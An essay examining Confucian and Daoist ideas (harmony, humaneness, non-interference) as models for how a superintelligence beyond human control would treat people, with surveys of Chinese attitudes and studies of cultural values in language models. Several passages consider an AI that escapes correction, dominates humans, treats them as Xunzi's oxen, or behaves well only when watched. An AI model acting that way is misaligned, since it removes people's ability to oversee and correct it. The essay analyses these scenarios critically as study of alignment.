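# Confucian harmony and Daoist non-interference as models of how a superintelligence would treat humans

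## What harmony, roles and non-interference mean in the Chinese classics

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make an AI's aims and conduct fit human intentions and values, assumes that people will keep some control over the system by retraining it, restricting what it can access or switching it off. If a superintelligence became too powerful for anyone to compel, people would lose that control, and their survival would depend on how it treated them. Some philosophers and AI researchers, most of them Chinese, have looked to Confucian and Daoist ethics for a model of how a superintelligence would treat humans.

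Confucianism takes its name from Confucius (551–479 BCE), whose followers collected his sayings in the *Analects*. Its other major early thinkers are Mencius and Xunzi. The classics of Daoism are the *Daodejing*, which tradition ascribes to Laozi, and the *Zhuangzi*. Most of this literature took shape between the sixth and third centuries BCE, while the Zhou kings were losing power and their former vassals fought one another. Its writers kept returning to the practical problem that a ruler holds power over people who cannot force him to use it well. The problem of superintelligence is similar, but the texts deal with princes and ministers, parents and children, and large and small states, so anyone who applies them to machines has to decide which role the machine plays.

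### Harmony and uniformity

In the Chinese classics, harmony (*he*) is an order in which different things adjust to and complete one another while staying different. The classics contrast it with open conflict and, less obviously, with uniformity (*tong*), which is agreement reached by making things the same. The best-known statement of the contrast with uniformity is *Analects* 13.23, which says that the noble person seeks harmony and not uniformity, while the petty person does the reverse. Confucius does not explain this twelve-character saying.

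Readers usually turn for an explanation to the *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle of the period, under the twentieth year of Duke Zhao of Lu (522 BCE). The lord of Qi, a large eastern state, remarked that his favourite, Liangqiu Ju, was the only man in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying replied that Ju merely conformed, and that harmony is more like a soup. In the translation that Frog in Well's *Like mixing water with water* (2009) reprints, a cook prepares fish and meat with water, fire, salt and plum vinegar, and balances the flavours by adding what is lacking and reducing what is too strong. A good minister treats policy the same way, pointing out what is wrong in a plan the ruler favours, so as to perfect it, and defending what is right in a plan the ruler rejects. Ju just approved whatever the lord approved, which Yan Ying compared to seasoning water with more water, a soup nobody would want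 to drink.

The *Guoyu*, a collection of speeches from the various states, contains a similar argument with an earlier setting. Shi Bo, a scribe at the Zhou court in the eighth century BCE, held that harmony produces things and sameness does not, since a single note does not make music and a single flavour does not make a meal. He expected the dynasty to fall because, he said, King You had rejected harmony in favour of uniformity and surrounded himself with people who echoed him. The king lost his capital and his life in 771 BCE, though the compilers worked long after the event and already knew the outcome. China Youth Daily's *Harmony Begets New Things* (2025) concludes from Shi Bo's remark that people in power have a duty to preserve the particular features of different people and things and let them flourish.

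Both speeches appeal to the ruler's own interest. Yan Ying promises him better decisions and Shi Bo promises survival. These arguments are persuasive to a human king because he needs other people's eyes and judgement. But they depend on that need, just as the cook adds salt because the fish tastes worse without it. If a superintelligence could supply every human perspective for itself, neither argument would give it a reason to keep humans around.

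The philosopher Chenyang Li develops the concept further in *Active Harmony, Passive Harmony, Freedom, and Domination* (2020), where he describes active harmony by five features: the parties differ; their differences produce tension; the tension pushes them to make allowances for each other; each party changes and grows in the process; and since no settlement is final, they have to keep renewing it. His example is a married couple who share burdens and benefits fairly and adjust to each other over the years. Two points in this account matter for a relationship with a machine. The change is mutual, so a superintelligence in active harmony with humans would let them change it as well as changing them. Li also denies that the parties must conform to an order fixed in advance, by a god or anyone else.

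The soup fits this second point badly, because the cook decides what counts as too salty and the fish is eaten by a gentleman. Yan Ying's other comparison, with music, fits Li's reading better, since the high and low notes, the fast and the slow, all remain while the piece is playing. Anyone who offers harmony as a model for superintelligence should probably say whether the machine would be one of the ingredients or the cook who judges the balance between them.

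*Difference to One* (He 2019) argues from early dictionaries and from the *Mozi*, the book of a rival school, that *tong*, the word translated as "uniformity" in the slogan "harmony, not uniformity", means different things becoming one in some respect. On that account, even a soup involves *tong* in a broad sense, because many ingredients become one dish, and the difference between Yan Ying and Ju lies in the respect in which ruler and minister are supposed to become one. The classics also use the word with approval, as when the *Book of Rites* calls its ideal society *da-tong*, often translated Great Unity. So the slogan condemns the kind of agreement Ju offered, and leaves room for humans and machines to share some principles.

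### The charge that harmony serves the strong

Many people distrust talk of harmony, with reason. Li (2008), in *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism*, reports that in China today, to say someone has "been harmonized" means that they have been subjected to government control. Li concedes that Chinese rulers from antiquity to the present have tended to suppress individuals for the sake of the state in the name of harmony. He also grants that early Confucianism took on a bias against women from its patriarchal society. Xie (2026), in *Alternative AI Philosophy*, goes further and treats support for patriarchal power as the ultimate effect of the Confucian virtues. Liberals object more generally that an ethic that asks individuals to find their good within the good of the whole will sacrifice them when the two conflict.

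Yan Ying's minister is the standard reply, and a good one as far as it goes. In the story, a minister who never contradicts his ruler has not achieved harmony with him, and the duke who enjoys the agreement has misunderstood his own court. Li uses this to distinguish hierarchy from domination, which he defines as one party controlling another by force or by the threat of bad consequences, spoken or unspoken. Domination can be "hard", as in slavery or invasion, or "soft", and he takes Ju's case to be soft because the duke never had to threaten, since both men knew the duke held the power. (Li infers the fear from the duke's position. The passage doesn't mention any, and Ju may simply have liked being the favourite.) Li argues that hierarchy without domination is still possible if the minister can voice his own opinion and can settle some matters on his own judgement without arbitrary interference.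 David Wong reads the tradition in much the same way. In *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State* (2025), he finds in the early Confucian ideal a recognition that people must accommodate disagreement and contest, though his earlier article *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020) allows that harmony and freedom of thought can always collide.

The reply leaves out what the minister should do if he objects, as Yan Ying tells him to, and the ruler does not listen. Li recognizes this problem and draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines domination as having arbitrary power over others, whether or not anyone uses it. Confucius, living long before democracy, could imagine nothing better than a benevolent king who chose not to abuse his people. Li thinks modern Confucians should want more than that and should use democratic means to protect people against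 domination. But elections and courts could not restrain a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can compel. By Pettit's definition, it would dominate humans however kindly it treated them. A Confucian who accepts the hypothesis can therefore hope for nothing better than a ruler who restrains himself, as Confucius did. One who finds that intolerable could reasonably conclude that such a machine should never be allowed to exist, but that conclusion is not a model of how it would treat humans.

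Xunzi gives another reason for caution. He observes that humans are weaker than oxen and slower than horses, yet put both to work. He attributes this to the human ability to form communities with divided roles. In his account, dividing roles brings harmony, harmony brings unity, and unity brings the strength to master other creatures. Harmony here holds among the members of a group and gives them power over those outside it. A society of AI systems could be harmonious in this sense and still treat humans the way humans treat oxen.

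### Humaneness, ritual propriety and the five relationships

Two ideas give Confucian harmony its content. Humaneness (*ren*) is the central virtue, a caring disposition towards others. When a disciple asked Confucius about it, he answered that it was to love people (*Analects* 12.22). Ritual propriety (*li*) means the shared norms and forms that govern conduct between people in their roles, from table manners to state sacrifices. In *Analects* 1.12, the disciple You Ruo calls harmony the most precious thing that ritual achieves, and warns that people who pursue harmony for its own sake, without the discipline of ritual, will not achieve it.

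Xunzi gives the most hard-headed account of why ritual is needed. He thinks that people naturally seek their own advantage, that without restraint they compete and fall into disorder, and that early leaders established ritual to prevent this. In *Analects* 2.3, Confucius says that people ruled by decrees and punishments learn to avoid getting caught, while people led by virtue and ritual come to feel shame at doing wrong. This contrast is relevant to the worry that an AI might behave well only under observation, although Confucius had in mind subjects who could already feel shame.

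*Mencius* 3A4 lists five relationships that a sage-king had his minister of instruction teach the people, because he feared that people who were fed and clothed but untaught would live like animals. Each has its own standard: affection between parent and child, rightness between ruler and minister, separate functions for husband and wife, proper order between old and young, and trust between friends. In four of the five, the roles are unequal, and each side owes the other different duties. Li quotes the *Book of Rites*, in which the father should be caring and the son filial, the elder brother gentle and the younger respectful. Filial piety (*xiao*) is the child's duty to respect and care for their parents. In politics, according to *Analects* 3.19, the ruler should treat ministers with ritual propriety and the ministers should serve him loyally.

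These relational roles help make people who they are, as well as regulating their conduct. Kim (2025), in *Philosophizing in the Era of AI*, describes the Confucian individual as a "relational self", someone born into a web of family and social ties whose first task is to carry out the responsibilities that come with them. A superintelligence would not be born into such a web. People would have to assign it a place, or it would have to take one, and proposals about AI differ over which. Its place matters all the more because Confucian love is graded, with affection for family, care for people and regard for things differing in kind and strength. How a superintelligence treated humans would therefore depend heavily on whether it regarded them as kin, strangers or things.

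*Mencius* 3A4, which lists the five relationships, also argues against a school that wanted rulers to plough alongside their subjects. Mencius answers that some people work with their minds and others with their strength, and that those who work with their minds govern the others. He is defending the division of labour, and the sages he praises wear themselves out for the people, but a reader could still use the passage to justify rule by the greatest available intelligence.

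### When a large state serves a small one

The classical passage closest to the problem of superintelligence is about foreign policy. In book 1B3 of the *Mencius*, King Xuan of Qi asks how he should deal with neighbouring states, and Mencius replies, "Only a benevolent ruler can render service to a state smaller than his own." The word he uses for service ordinarily describes what a minister does for a lord or a son for his parents, so he is asking for much more than restraint. For example, King Tang, who later founded the Shang dynasty, served the small state of Ge, and King Wen of Zhou served the Kun tribes. Mencius says a small state needs a wise ruler to serve a large one, and names King Tai, who served the Xunyu tribes, and King Goujian of Yue, who served Wu.

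He also says that a ruler who serves a weaker state does so out of delight in Heaven's mandate (Heaven here being roughly the moral order of the world), while a ruler who serves a stronger one does so out of awe of it. The small state is safe because of the character of the large state's ruler, and there is no treaty or balance of forces in the passage.

The story of Tang and Ge in 3B5, two books later, shows what such service means when interests clash. The lord of Ge neglected his ancestral sacrifices, saying he had no animals to offer. Tang sent him oxen and sheep, and he ate them. He then said he had no grain, so Tang sent his own people to till Ge's fields, with the old and weak carrying food to the workers. The lord of Ge robbed the people carrying food and killed those who resisted, including a boy bringing millet and meat. Tang then went to war and defeated him. Mencius insists everyone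 understood that Tang was avenging a common family, not seeking Ge's wealth. The story presents Tang as patient and generous. But he also decided by himself what Ge's religious duties were, when Ge had failed in them and what the penalty should be, and the story doesn't report what Ge's people thought about any of this.

The examples of the weak serving the strong are complicated by later events too. Goujian served Wu after it defeated him in war, but he spent some twenty years rebuilding his strength and destroyed Wu in 473 BCE. A superintelligence that knew this history might conclude that humans who served it could later turn on it.

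Mencius believed that some powerful rulers had been humane, but he did not think that power made people humane or that the strong would usually behave like Tang. In *Mencius* 4A7 he says that when the Way prevails, those of lesser virtue serve those of greater virtue, and when it does not, the small serve the large and the weak serve the strong. He attributes both conditions to Heaven. His example of the second is Duke Jing of Qi, the same duke who had been so pleased with Liangqiu Ju. The duke could not give orders to other states and knew that refusing to take them would leave him isolated, so he wept and married his daughter to the ruler of Wu.

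### Non-interference and naturalness

Daoists object to most of this programme. In Li's summary, they think that Confucians try too hard, that harmony people set out to create is artificial, and that the effort is in vain. The Daoist alternative is non-interference (*wu wei*), which Xie defines as the absence of unnatural or forced intervention. Although the term literally means "non-action", in this literature it covers any way of acting that neither forces things nor imposes one's own purposes on them. Laozi recommends it above all to rulers.

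Non-interference is paired with naturalness (*ziran*), what a thing is and does of itself when nothing forces it. *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism* (Zhu, Mah and Cho, 2026), a study of Daoist ideas for the design of interactive technology, splits the Chinese word into "self" and "so" and translates it literally as "self-soing". When someone who could intervene practices non-interference, others can be natural in this sense.

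Li calls the resulting relationship passive harmony and illustrates it with chapter 80 of the *Daodejing*, where people in two neighbouring countries hear each other's roosters and dogs but never visit. Neither side subjugates or helps the other. To explain why he ranks this below active harmony, Li compares an amateur and an experienced mountaineer left alone in the wilderness. Both are equally free from interference, but the mountaineer is much more likely to get out alive. People who had come to rely on machines for their food and medicine would be in the amateur's position if the machines withdrew. But Li admits that passive harmony protects vulnerable parties from aggression. For humans facing a superintelligence they could not resist, that protection might be worth more than help.

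Passive harmony also requires enough space for both sides. Laozi's two countries each have their own land and want nothing from across the border. Non-interference alone does not determine whether a superintelligence would want something that humans use, because that depends on its aims.

### Target, prediction, hope or advice

A claim such as "a superintelligence will live in harmony with humans" can mean several things, and evidence about one may be useless for judging another.

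Harmony may be meant as a design target, a property that developers try to build into a system and can test for. Yan Ying's minister supplies a fairly good target. Developers could give an AI adviser a plan that its user loves but that has a serious fault, and see whether the adviser points the fault out. Harmony as a whole is much harder to test. Li treats it as a matter of degree, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony*. That helps, but somebody would still have to say how to measure the degrees. Any such test would also take place while humans can still correct the system, so it may not show how the system will behave once they can't.

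The claim that a superintelligence would treat humans harmoniously can also be read as a prediction of what it would do whether or not anyone had built harmony into it. Shi Bo's argument could support this prediction: if uniformity is sterile, a sufficiently far-sighted mind will recognize this and preserve what differs from it. But King You preferred flatterers even though a scribe at his court could explain the argument. The prediction also needs evidence about how artificial minds acquire their aims and whether humans would be among the differences worth preserving.

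A hope is weaker than either. It is a wish about the machine's character, with no method for producing that character and no reason to expect it. Confucius's career suggests that his benevolent king was largely a hope. He spent more than a decade travelling between courts in search of a ruler who would adopt his programme, and did not find one. Finally, the sentence may be advice to humans on how to behave towards a stronger mind, like the advice Mencius gives the rulers of small states. Such advice can be sound even if nobody knows how to build a humane machine, though what it can achieve depends on the machine.

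The classics give several reasons why a stronger party might have regard for a weaker one, and these fail under different conditions. The ruler may need what others contribute, as Yan Ying and Shi Bo argue; he may be humane, like Tang; he may occupy a role that carries duties; or he may have no purposes he wishes to impose. Need ends when the others have nothing left to contribute, and a role binds only someone who accepts it. Humaneness is more reliable than either, but Confucians expect it to take long cultivation in beings who begin life in families.

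Conflicts of interest are a harder test for a theory of harmony, because almost any arrangement looks harmonious when no two parties want the same thing. Li would settle them by equity, by which he means that each party gets its due in the long run, not that all get equal shares. He admits that working out what is due is one of the greatest difficulties for any theory of harmony, and says it depends on circumstances. In ancient times a person's due was decent clothes, nutritious food, enough rest and appropriate recognition; today it would also include vacations and travel. A superintelligence could give humans all of this but no say in large decisions, and the principle of giving each party its due would not be enough to show that this was wrong.

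## The claim that Chinese traditions are ready for superior beings

Several recent writers claim that people shaped by Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism are better prepared than Westerners to live beside a mind greater than their own. This claim concerns the weaker party, while the classics describe how a strong party ought to treat a weak one. If the writers are right, there would at least be humans willing to live in harmony with a superintelligence.

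Much of this discussion goes back to the Berggruen Institute, a research organization that promotes exchange between Eastern and Western thinkers. In late 2017 its China Center began to bring Chinese AI scientists together with philosophers. They discussed what ethical framework should govern relations between humans and machines, and which human values, if any, machines should learn, according to *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the institute's press release for the resulting book. Seventeen authors contributed to the book. Citic Press published it in Chinese in March 2020, and an English edition followed in 2021.

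The chapters differ in mood. The AI scientist Zeng Yi wrote about building a harmonious society of humans and AI, and the philosopher Robin Wang asked whether machines can flow like the Dao. But Chenyang Li mentioned the end of humanity in his title, and Zhao Tingyang warned in his that the endless advance of technology may be a dangerous gamble. Bertrand (2026), in *What’s left for us after AI?*, quotes Zhao as saying that trying to make AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake".

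At least one of the workshops was mostly about AI short of superintelligence. *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, the Berggruen Institute's report on a meeting of sixteen speakers at Peking University, states as fact that AI could not, for the time being, threaten human existence. The participants worried about biased algorithms, cyberattacks and the dominance of great powers, and the scientists among them ranked digital ethics near the top of their concerns.

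### Song's explanation for the lack of panic

Bing Song, who directs the China Center and edited the book, gives her own view in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for *Noema*, the institute's magazine. She tries to explain why the existential risk from AI has caused much less panic in China than in the West.

Song begins with the place of humans in the world. In the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, an ancient text that both Confucians and Daoists draw on, heaven, earth and humanity form a triad. Humans have a special ability to learn from nature and help it flourish, but they are part of nature and do well only by following its laws. Buddhists go further and regard humans as one of many kinds of sentient beings, all equal. Song concludes that none of the three traditions puts humans at the top of the universe. Presumably this implies, though she does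 not say so, that a being that surpassed humans would not displace them from a position these traditions had given them.

Her next premise is that change is normal. The *I Ching* describes a world that is always changing, Zhuangzi taught people to adapt to circumstances, and Buddhists hold that everything people perceive is impermanent. Someone who grew up with these ideas might see the upheaval of a machine age as one more change to live through.

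Song writes that people have always lived with other forms of existence that may be more capable than they are in some ways. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so AI could be one more kind of superior being. She reports that some Confucian and Daoist scholars have started to think of AIs as possible companions or friends, with a place in the ethical order.

Song also finds in all three traditions the belief that a good society begins with people improving themselves. She infers that humans will create morally sound AI only if they are ethically reflective and responsible. This is the only part of her argument that bears on how a machine would behave, though it is about the character of the machine's makers.

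The triad supports caution about AI about as well as it supports calm. Song herself says AI is not a natural development, so a philosopher who values the unity of humans and nature should want people to guide it and sometimes suppress it. Many philosophers in China have called for this. She finds that Confucians are the most alarmed, because robots that care for old people or stand in for relatives threaten the family ties that Confucian ethics is based on.

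Another, simpler reason for the calm is that many Chinese philosophers, according to Song, doubt that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. This weakens the argument considerably, because people who do not expect to meet a superior being have not shown that they would be at ease with one. Calm based on this doubt should fade as machines become more capable.

The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk doubts that the old outlook still has much hold in China. In *The East Has A Philosophy For The Future*, Gardels recalls suggesting to him that Daoism was the right philosophy for the present. Sloterdijk agreed in the abstract, but replied that the instrumental reason of the Western Enlightenment had colonized the Eastern mind, and that the old Asian worldview had disappeared from where it began. Gardels took this objection to Yuk Hui, a philosopher who thinks China could develop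 technology out of its own cosmology, and asked what such technology would look like, since its main products so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui answered by asking how Chinese thought could produce a new framework for scientific progress, so even a sympathetic philosopher treats this as work that people still have to do.

### Immortals, spirits and machines

Gai Fei, who teaches Chinese philosophy at Yunnan University and studies Daoist religious practice, gave a more detailed comparison with supernatural beings in August 2020, at an online workshop held by the China Center and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. *AI Narratives*, the Berggruen Institute's report on the event, summarizes her comparison. In Greek myth and the monotheistic religions, gods rank above humans, and Western ghosts and demons are often frightening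 creatures that refuse to communicate. Chinese supernatural beings are more accessible. They deal with people regularly and may bless those who treat them well, and in Daoist thought humans can become deities themselves. The institute infers that people with this background are less likely to see a superhuman AI as a rival, and that such an AI can coexist harmoniously with humans.

The stories support only the inference about people's attitudes. They may well affect what people expect of a superior being, but they are not evidence of what the being will do. People made up the spirits, whereas a machine's conduct depends on how its developers trained it and what aims it ended up with. Chinese folklore also has vengeful ghosts and fox spirits who ruin the men they seduce, but those stories don't show that AI will be malicious.

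The details of the comparison are not very encouraging either. Many Daoist immortals were once human, and a spirit who rewards good treatment presumably values it. A superintelligence would have no human past and might have no use for anything people could offer it. The same objection applies to Yan Ying's argument that a ruler needs his minister's dissent.

Human calm could still matter if an AI's conduct towards people depended on their conduct towards it. People who welcomed it would then fare better than people who tried to enslave it. This is a hypothesis about machines and needs evidence from them, which developers could gather, at least roughly, by varying how users treat present systems. If the hypothesis is false, calm may do harm, because people who expect an AI to be benign have less reason to check it before they accept it.

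Zhang Baichun, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, however, told the same workshop that he found Confucians, Daoists and followers of Mozi apprehensive about new technology in the ancient texts. Zhuangzi disapproved even of a device for drawing water from a well, because he thought clever devices went with a scheming mind. Leading thinkers of the time regarded automatic machines and weapons as supernatural, much as Gai expects modern people to class machines with the spirits, and this made them more suspicious of the technology.

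Zhang added that philosophical disdain for technology did little to hold it back in any dynasty. If so, knowing a country's philosophy may not help much in predicting what it will build.

### What people in China want from AI

Evidence partly supports Song's claim that Chinese people are more at ease with AI. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues started from a theory in cultural psychology that European Americans tend to see the self as independent of its surroundings, while Chinese people tend to see it as connected to them. In a pilot study, they asked 373 people to choose among seven pictures of a person and the environment, with arrows of different sizes showing which influenced the other more. On a scale where 7 meant that the person strongly influences the environment, the Chinese average was 3.62 and the European American average was 4.47.

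The main study used answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese. Each participant read about one of six imagined AI systems, such as a home manager, a teaching system or a tool for wildlife conservation. They rated how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected with it. They also described their ideal AI by choosing one feature from each of nine pairs, for instance whether it would have feelings.

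| Average answer | Chinese | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over AI (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.08 | 4.21 |
| Importance of connection with AI (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| Preference for AI with autonomy, feelings and a social presence (1 to 2) | 1.68 | 1.36 | 1.24 |

The Chinese and European American respondents differed most in the features they chose for an AI. About three quarters of the Chinese respondents preferred an AI with autonomy, compared with 28% of the European Americans. About half preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, compared with a fifth of the European Americans. The groups differed much less in how much they wanted control over AI, and Ge and colleagues point out that the Chinese respondents, on average, still wanted it.

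The samples were small and not well matched. The Chinese group was 70% male and almost nine years younger on average than the European American group, although the differences the study found remained after adjustment for gender, age, income and familiarity with AI. The study also bears only indirectly on Song's argument, because none of the six systems was a superintelligence and the survey did not ask about immortals or the *I Ching*.

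Larger polls also show high enthusiasm in China. The polling company Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of respondents there were excited about AI, compared with 79% in India, 77% in Thailand, 76% in Indonesia and 74% in South Korea. More than 60% in both India and Thailand were also nervous about it. Indonesia is mostly Muslim and India mostly Hindu, so Confucian or Daoist teaching can hardly explain the excitement there. People can also be excited about AI without fully trusting it. In China, 79% said they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets that Ipsos compared on this question.

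Opinion of AI has also changed too fast for ancient philosophy to explain it fully. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, includes an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from spring 2025. The share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products had risen by nine percentage points since 2022, compared with twelve in Germany. The index also includes a University of Melbourne survey in which more than 80% of employees in each of China, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates regularly used AI at work. That survey was conducted online, which can over-represent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, but the pattern seems to follow economic development more than religion or philosophy.

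Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, offers such an explanation, tracing China's approach to AI to its modern history of using science for development and state-building. Dreyer (2026), in *Whose AI Will Rule The World?*, prefers a different cultural cause from Song's: the Chinese written language, which he describes as a map of interlocking patterns, well suited to a digital age. The polls cannot distinguish between these explanations, since all of them predict optimism about AI in China.

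### Whether a Confucian culture would build gentler machines

Some writers go further than Song and expect Chinese culture to improve the technology itself. In November 2025 Jan Krikke argued in Asia Times that the most culturally prepared societies will be best placed to steer superintelligence, and that China's Confucian and Daoist background prepares it better than most. He relies on Lawrence Taub, an American futurist who divided history into ages dominated by spiritual leaders, warriors, merchants and workers, with a new spiritual age to come. In Taub's scheme the age of workers peaks in Confucian East Asia, which perfects the machines that make work unnecessary. Krikke expects people there to ask how a superior machine can serve the long-term flourishing of the whole, while he expects Westerners to ask how to protect individual freedom from it.

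His figures measure China's technological strength. He cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute count in which China led in 57 of 64 critical technologies between 2019 and 2023, up from 3 between 2003 and 2007. That may help predict who will build a superintelligence, but it doesn't help predict how gently the machine will treat people. A machine that served the whole could also sacrifice individuals to it, which is a long-standing liberal objection to harmony.

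Krikke sees some of the danger, and warns that an exhausted elite might fuse humans and machines into a permanent hierarchy and defend it in neo-Confucian language. He also reports that William Kelly, an expert on Taub, thinks East Asia will face the same spiritual void as the West when compulsory work ends.

In *China's Confucian AI vs America's oligarchic version*, *South China Morning Post* columnist Alex Lo (2026) uses "Confucian" in a more practical sense. He credits Chinese officials and bosses with a sense of social responsibility towards citizens and workers, and accuses American technology executives of developing AI however they like as long as they win. He cites the more than 123,000 job cuts that the technology industry had announced by early June 2026. He may be right about the employers, but a considerate employer can still build an AI system with bad aims.

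If Confucian culture did pass into AI, the language models that Chinese companies train should show some trace of it. Several groups of researchers have looked for one, with mixed results. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested Chinese and American models with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey, which measure people's values. All the models responded more like American participants than Chinese ones, even though the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values.

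*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports a similar result from a survey developed by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who compared national cultures on dimensions such as the acceptance of unequal power. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave answers close to those of Americans. Their answers were not close to Chinese ones, even when the researchers prompted them in Chinese or told them to reflect Chinese culture. But the same methods did bring the answers of two American models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, acceptably close to Chinese ones.

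*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) gives the cultural claim more support. The predictions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched Chinese values on all of Hofstede's dimensions, although DeepSeek again resembled the American models on unequal power. The researchers suggest that Qwen's high score for accepting unequal power may reflect Confucian attitudes to family and formal authority. Even if they are right, accepting unequal power is not the same as being gentle, and a powerful machine with this trait might accept holding most of the power itself.

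*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the finding that most helps Krikke. On a values questionnaire, DeepSeek rated power and achievement as less important than ChatGPT and Gemini did, which is roughly what one would want in a superior being. But all of the models prioritized values such as benevolence and universalism, so the Chinese model was not unusual in its concern for others. The questionnaire also doesn't test whether a model would turn down power if offered it, which is much harder than rating power as unimportant.

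Differences that look cultural may have other causes. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how DeepSeek and four Western models rated the acceptability of conduct in morally ambiguous situations. In Mandarin, DeepSeek's ratings were stricter than the Western average for dilemmas about institutions (2.36 against 2.84) and more lenient for dilemmas between individuals (2.12 against 1.79). Confucian influence seems unlikely to explain this leniency, because personal relations are central to Confucian ethics. The researchers think content moderation in the Mandarin training is a more likely cause. The leniency also nearly disappeared in their other study, which used different scenarios and model versions.

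On this evidence, a developer's national culture does not reliably carry over to its models. Anyone who wants a Confucian machine will have to decide what "Confucian" means and train for it.

### Official control and the Nishan Forum

China's leadership has proposed to keep AI under human control rather than rely on the good character of a superior machine. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) listed how to get along with thinking machines among the questions of the time, a question that would have fit in the Berggruen workshops. His answer was that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", kept under control through laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He used an old musical image of harmony, that a single string cannot make music, but applied it to cooperation between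 countries. He compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop with both speed and stability, an image closer to Xunzi's horses than to the immortals.

He returned to the theme in September, saying that the United States and China have a responsibility to develop AI under human control, according to *Xi Jinping afirma que EUA e China têm responsabilidade* (2026), an AFP report published by Estado de Minas. Xi does not speak for China's philosophers, and his speeches are weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories will build. Still, anyone who expects China to welcome AI as another superior being has to explain why its leader keeps insisting on human control.

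Confucian scholars can be modest about what their tradition offers here. Xinhua's *Scholars explore how Confucian wisdom illuminates challenges in AI age* (2026) quotes Dimitra Amarantidou, of Shandong University's Advanced Institute for Confucian Studies, who said at the Nishan Forum that "Confucius cannot answer the question of how to regulate AI agents who turn rogue." She thinks he can help people reformulate the question and ask what it means to be human. She also draws on his focus on humaneness to advise keeping humans at the centre, which is hard to reconcile with Song's claim that the Chinese traditions never put them there. Amarantidou meant humaneness in the people who make and govern AI, whereas Chenyang Li's chapter in the Berggruen volume is about giving compassion to the machines.

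## Li Chenyang on giving machines compassion and rules

Chenyang Li, the philosopher of active harmony, discusses how people could make machines moral in "The Artificial Intelligence Challenge and the End of Humanity" (2021), his chapter of the Berggruen volume. The title uses "end" in two senses. Li thinks AI will end the belief that humans are special. He also thinks humanity should be the end of AI, meaning its purpose, and that people should therefore make advanced systems as ethical as they can.

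Li's first claim refers to the loss of human uniqueness, not to extinction. Copernicus removed people from the centre of the universe, Darwin took away their claim to a separate creation, and Freud took away much of their confidence in their own rationality. People could still claim superior intelligence, but machines are now starting to surpass them there too. Li argues that developers can copy into a machine anything people regard as uniquely human, including the traits that Confucians singled out. Mencius thought humans were unique because they cannot bear to see suffering, but a developer can program a robot to stop its task when it "perceives" suffering (the quotation marks are Li's). Xunzi thought the ability to form communities set humans apart, but combat robots can also coordinate.

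### A soft heart or social wiring

Mencius's best-known evidence that people are naturally compassionate is a thought experiment in 2A6, in which someone suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well. He says that anyone would feel alarm and compassion, and that the feeling would not come from wanting to win over the child's parents, wanting a good name among neighbours and friends, or disliking the sound of the child's cries. He calls this compassion the sprout of humaneness. The other three sprouts are disdain, which grows into righteousness; deference, which grows into ritual propriety; and the sense of approval and disapproval, which grows into wisdom. In his view, anyone who lacks one of the four is not human.

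Li reads "human" here as a moral term, not a biological one. On his reading, Mencius separated beings with a kind heart from beings without one, so a machine with a kind heart would count as human in this sense. Li calls this the soft-heart approach. He suggests implementing it with a "no-hurting" principle, an override that stops a robot from harming people, other living things or other robots. He thinks this would suit medical robots best, since doctors already have the maxim "first, do no harm".

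But an override of this kind is much less than the heart Mencius describes. Someone who watches the child fall into the well has not hurt it. Li also finds a Mencian motif in the novelist Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. That law covers the child at the well, but it gives no guidance when a robot cannot save everyone. JeeLoo Liu's *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (2023) describes an experiment in which Alan Winfield and colleagues gave a robot the task of keeping humans, played by other robots, from falling into a hole. It succeeded when one "human" was in danger. With two in danger, it dithered in almost half the trials and let both fall. A more capable machine would probably dither less, but it would still need some basis for choosing whom to save.

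Li's other approach comes from Xunzi, who thought that people are born with bad tendencies and that society has to make them moral. According to the *Xunzi*, what is good in people is their artifice (*wei*), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as the traits and habits they acquire through their own conscious actions, with the help of teachers and ritual. Li calls this the social wiring approach and thinks it suits machines better, because any morality a machine has will be something people made. A purely Xunzian machine would follow rules as a driverless car follows traffic rules. Li accepts that such a machine would have no overriding principle to protect humanity and would pursue its assigned goals whatever they were. Ordinary machines already have this problem, since a car can obey every traffic rule while taking someone to carry out a bombing.

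Xunzi's students become good by their own effort, which a superintelligence might lack. Developers train a language model with huge numbers of examples and corrections. This is more like drilling a student than writing in a rule, but nobody knows whether any of it counts as effort by the model. In Xunzi's account, people also accept restraint to avoid fighting one another. A superintelligence with no rivals would not have this motive, so its restraint would depend entirely on how well its training had worked.

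Li combines the two approaches into two principles. Advanced AI's primary goal must be to benefit humanity, and it must follow rules consistent with that goal. It may also act for its own benefit, as long as humanity's comes first. He thinks such machines could live with people as part of human communities, or as an extension of them.

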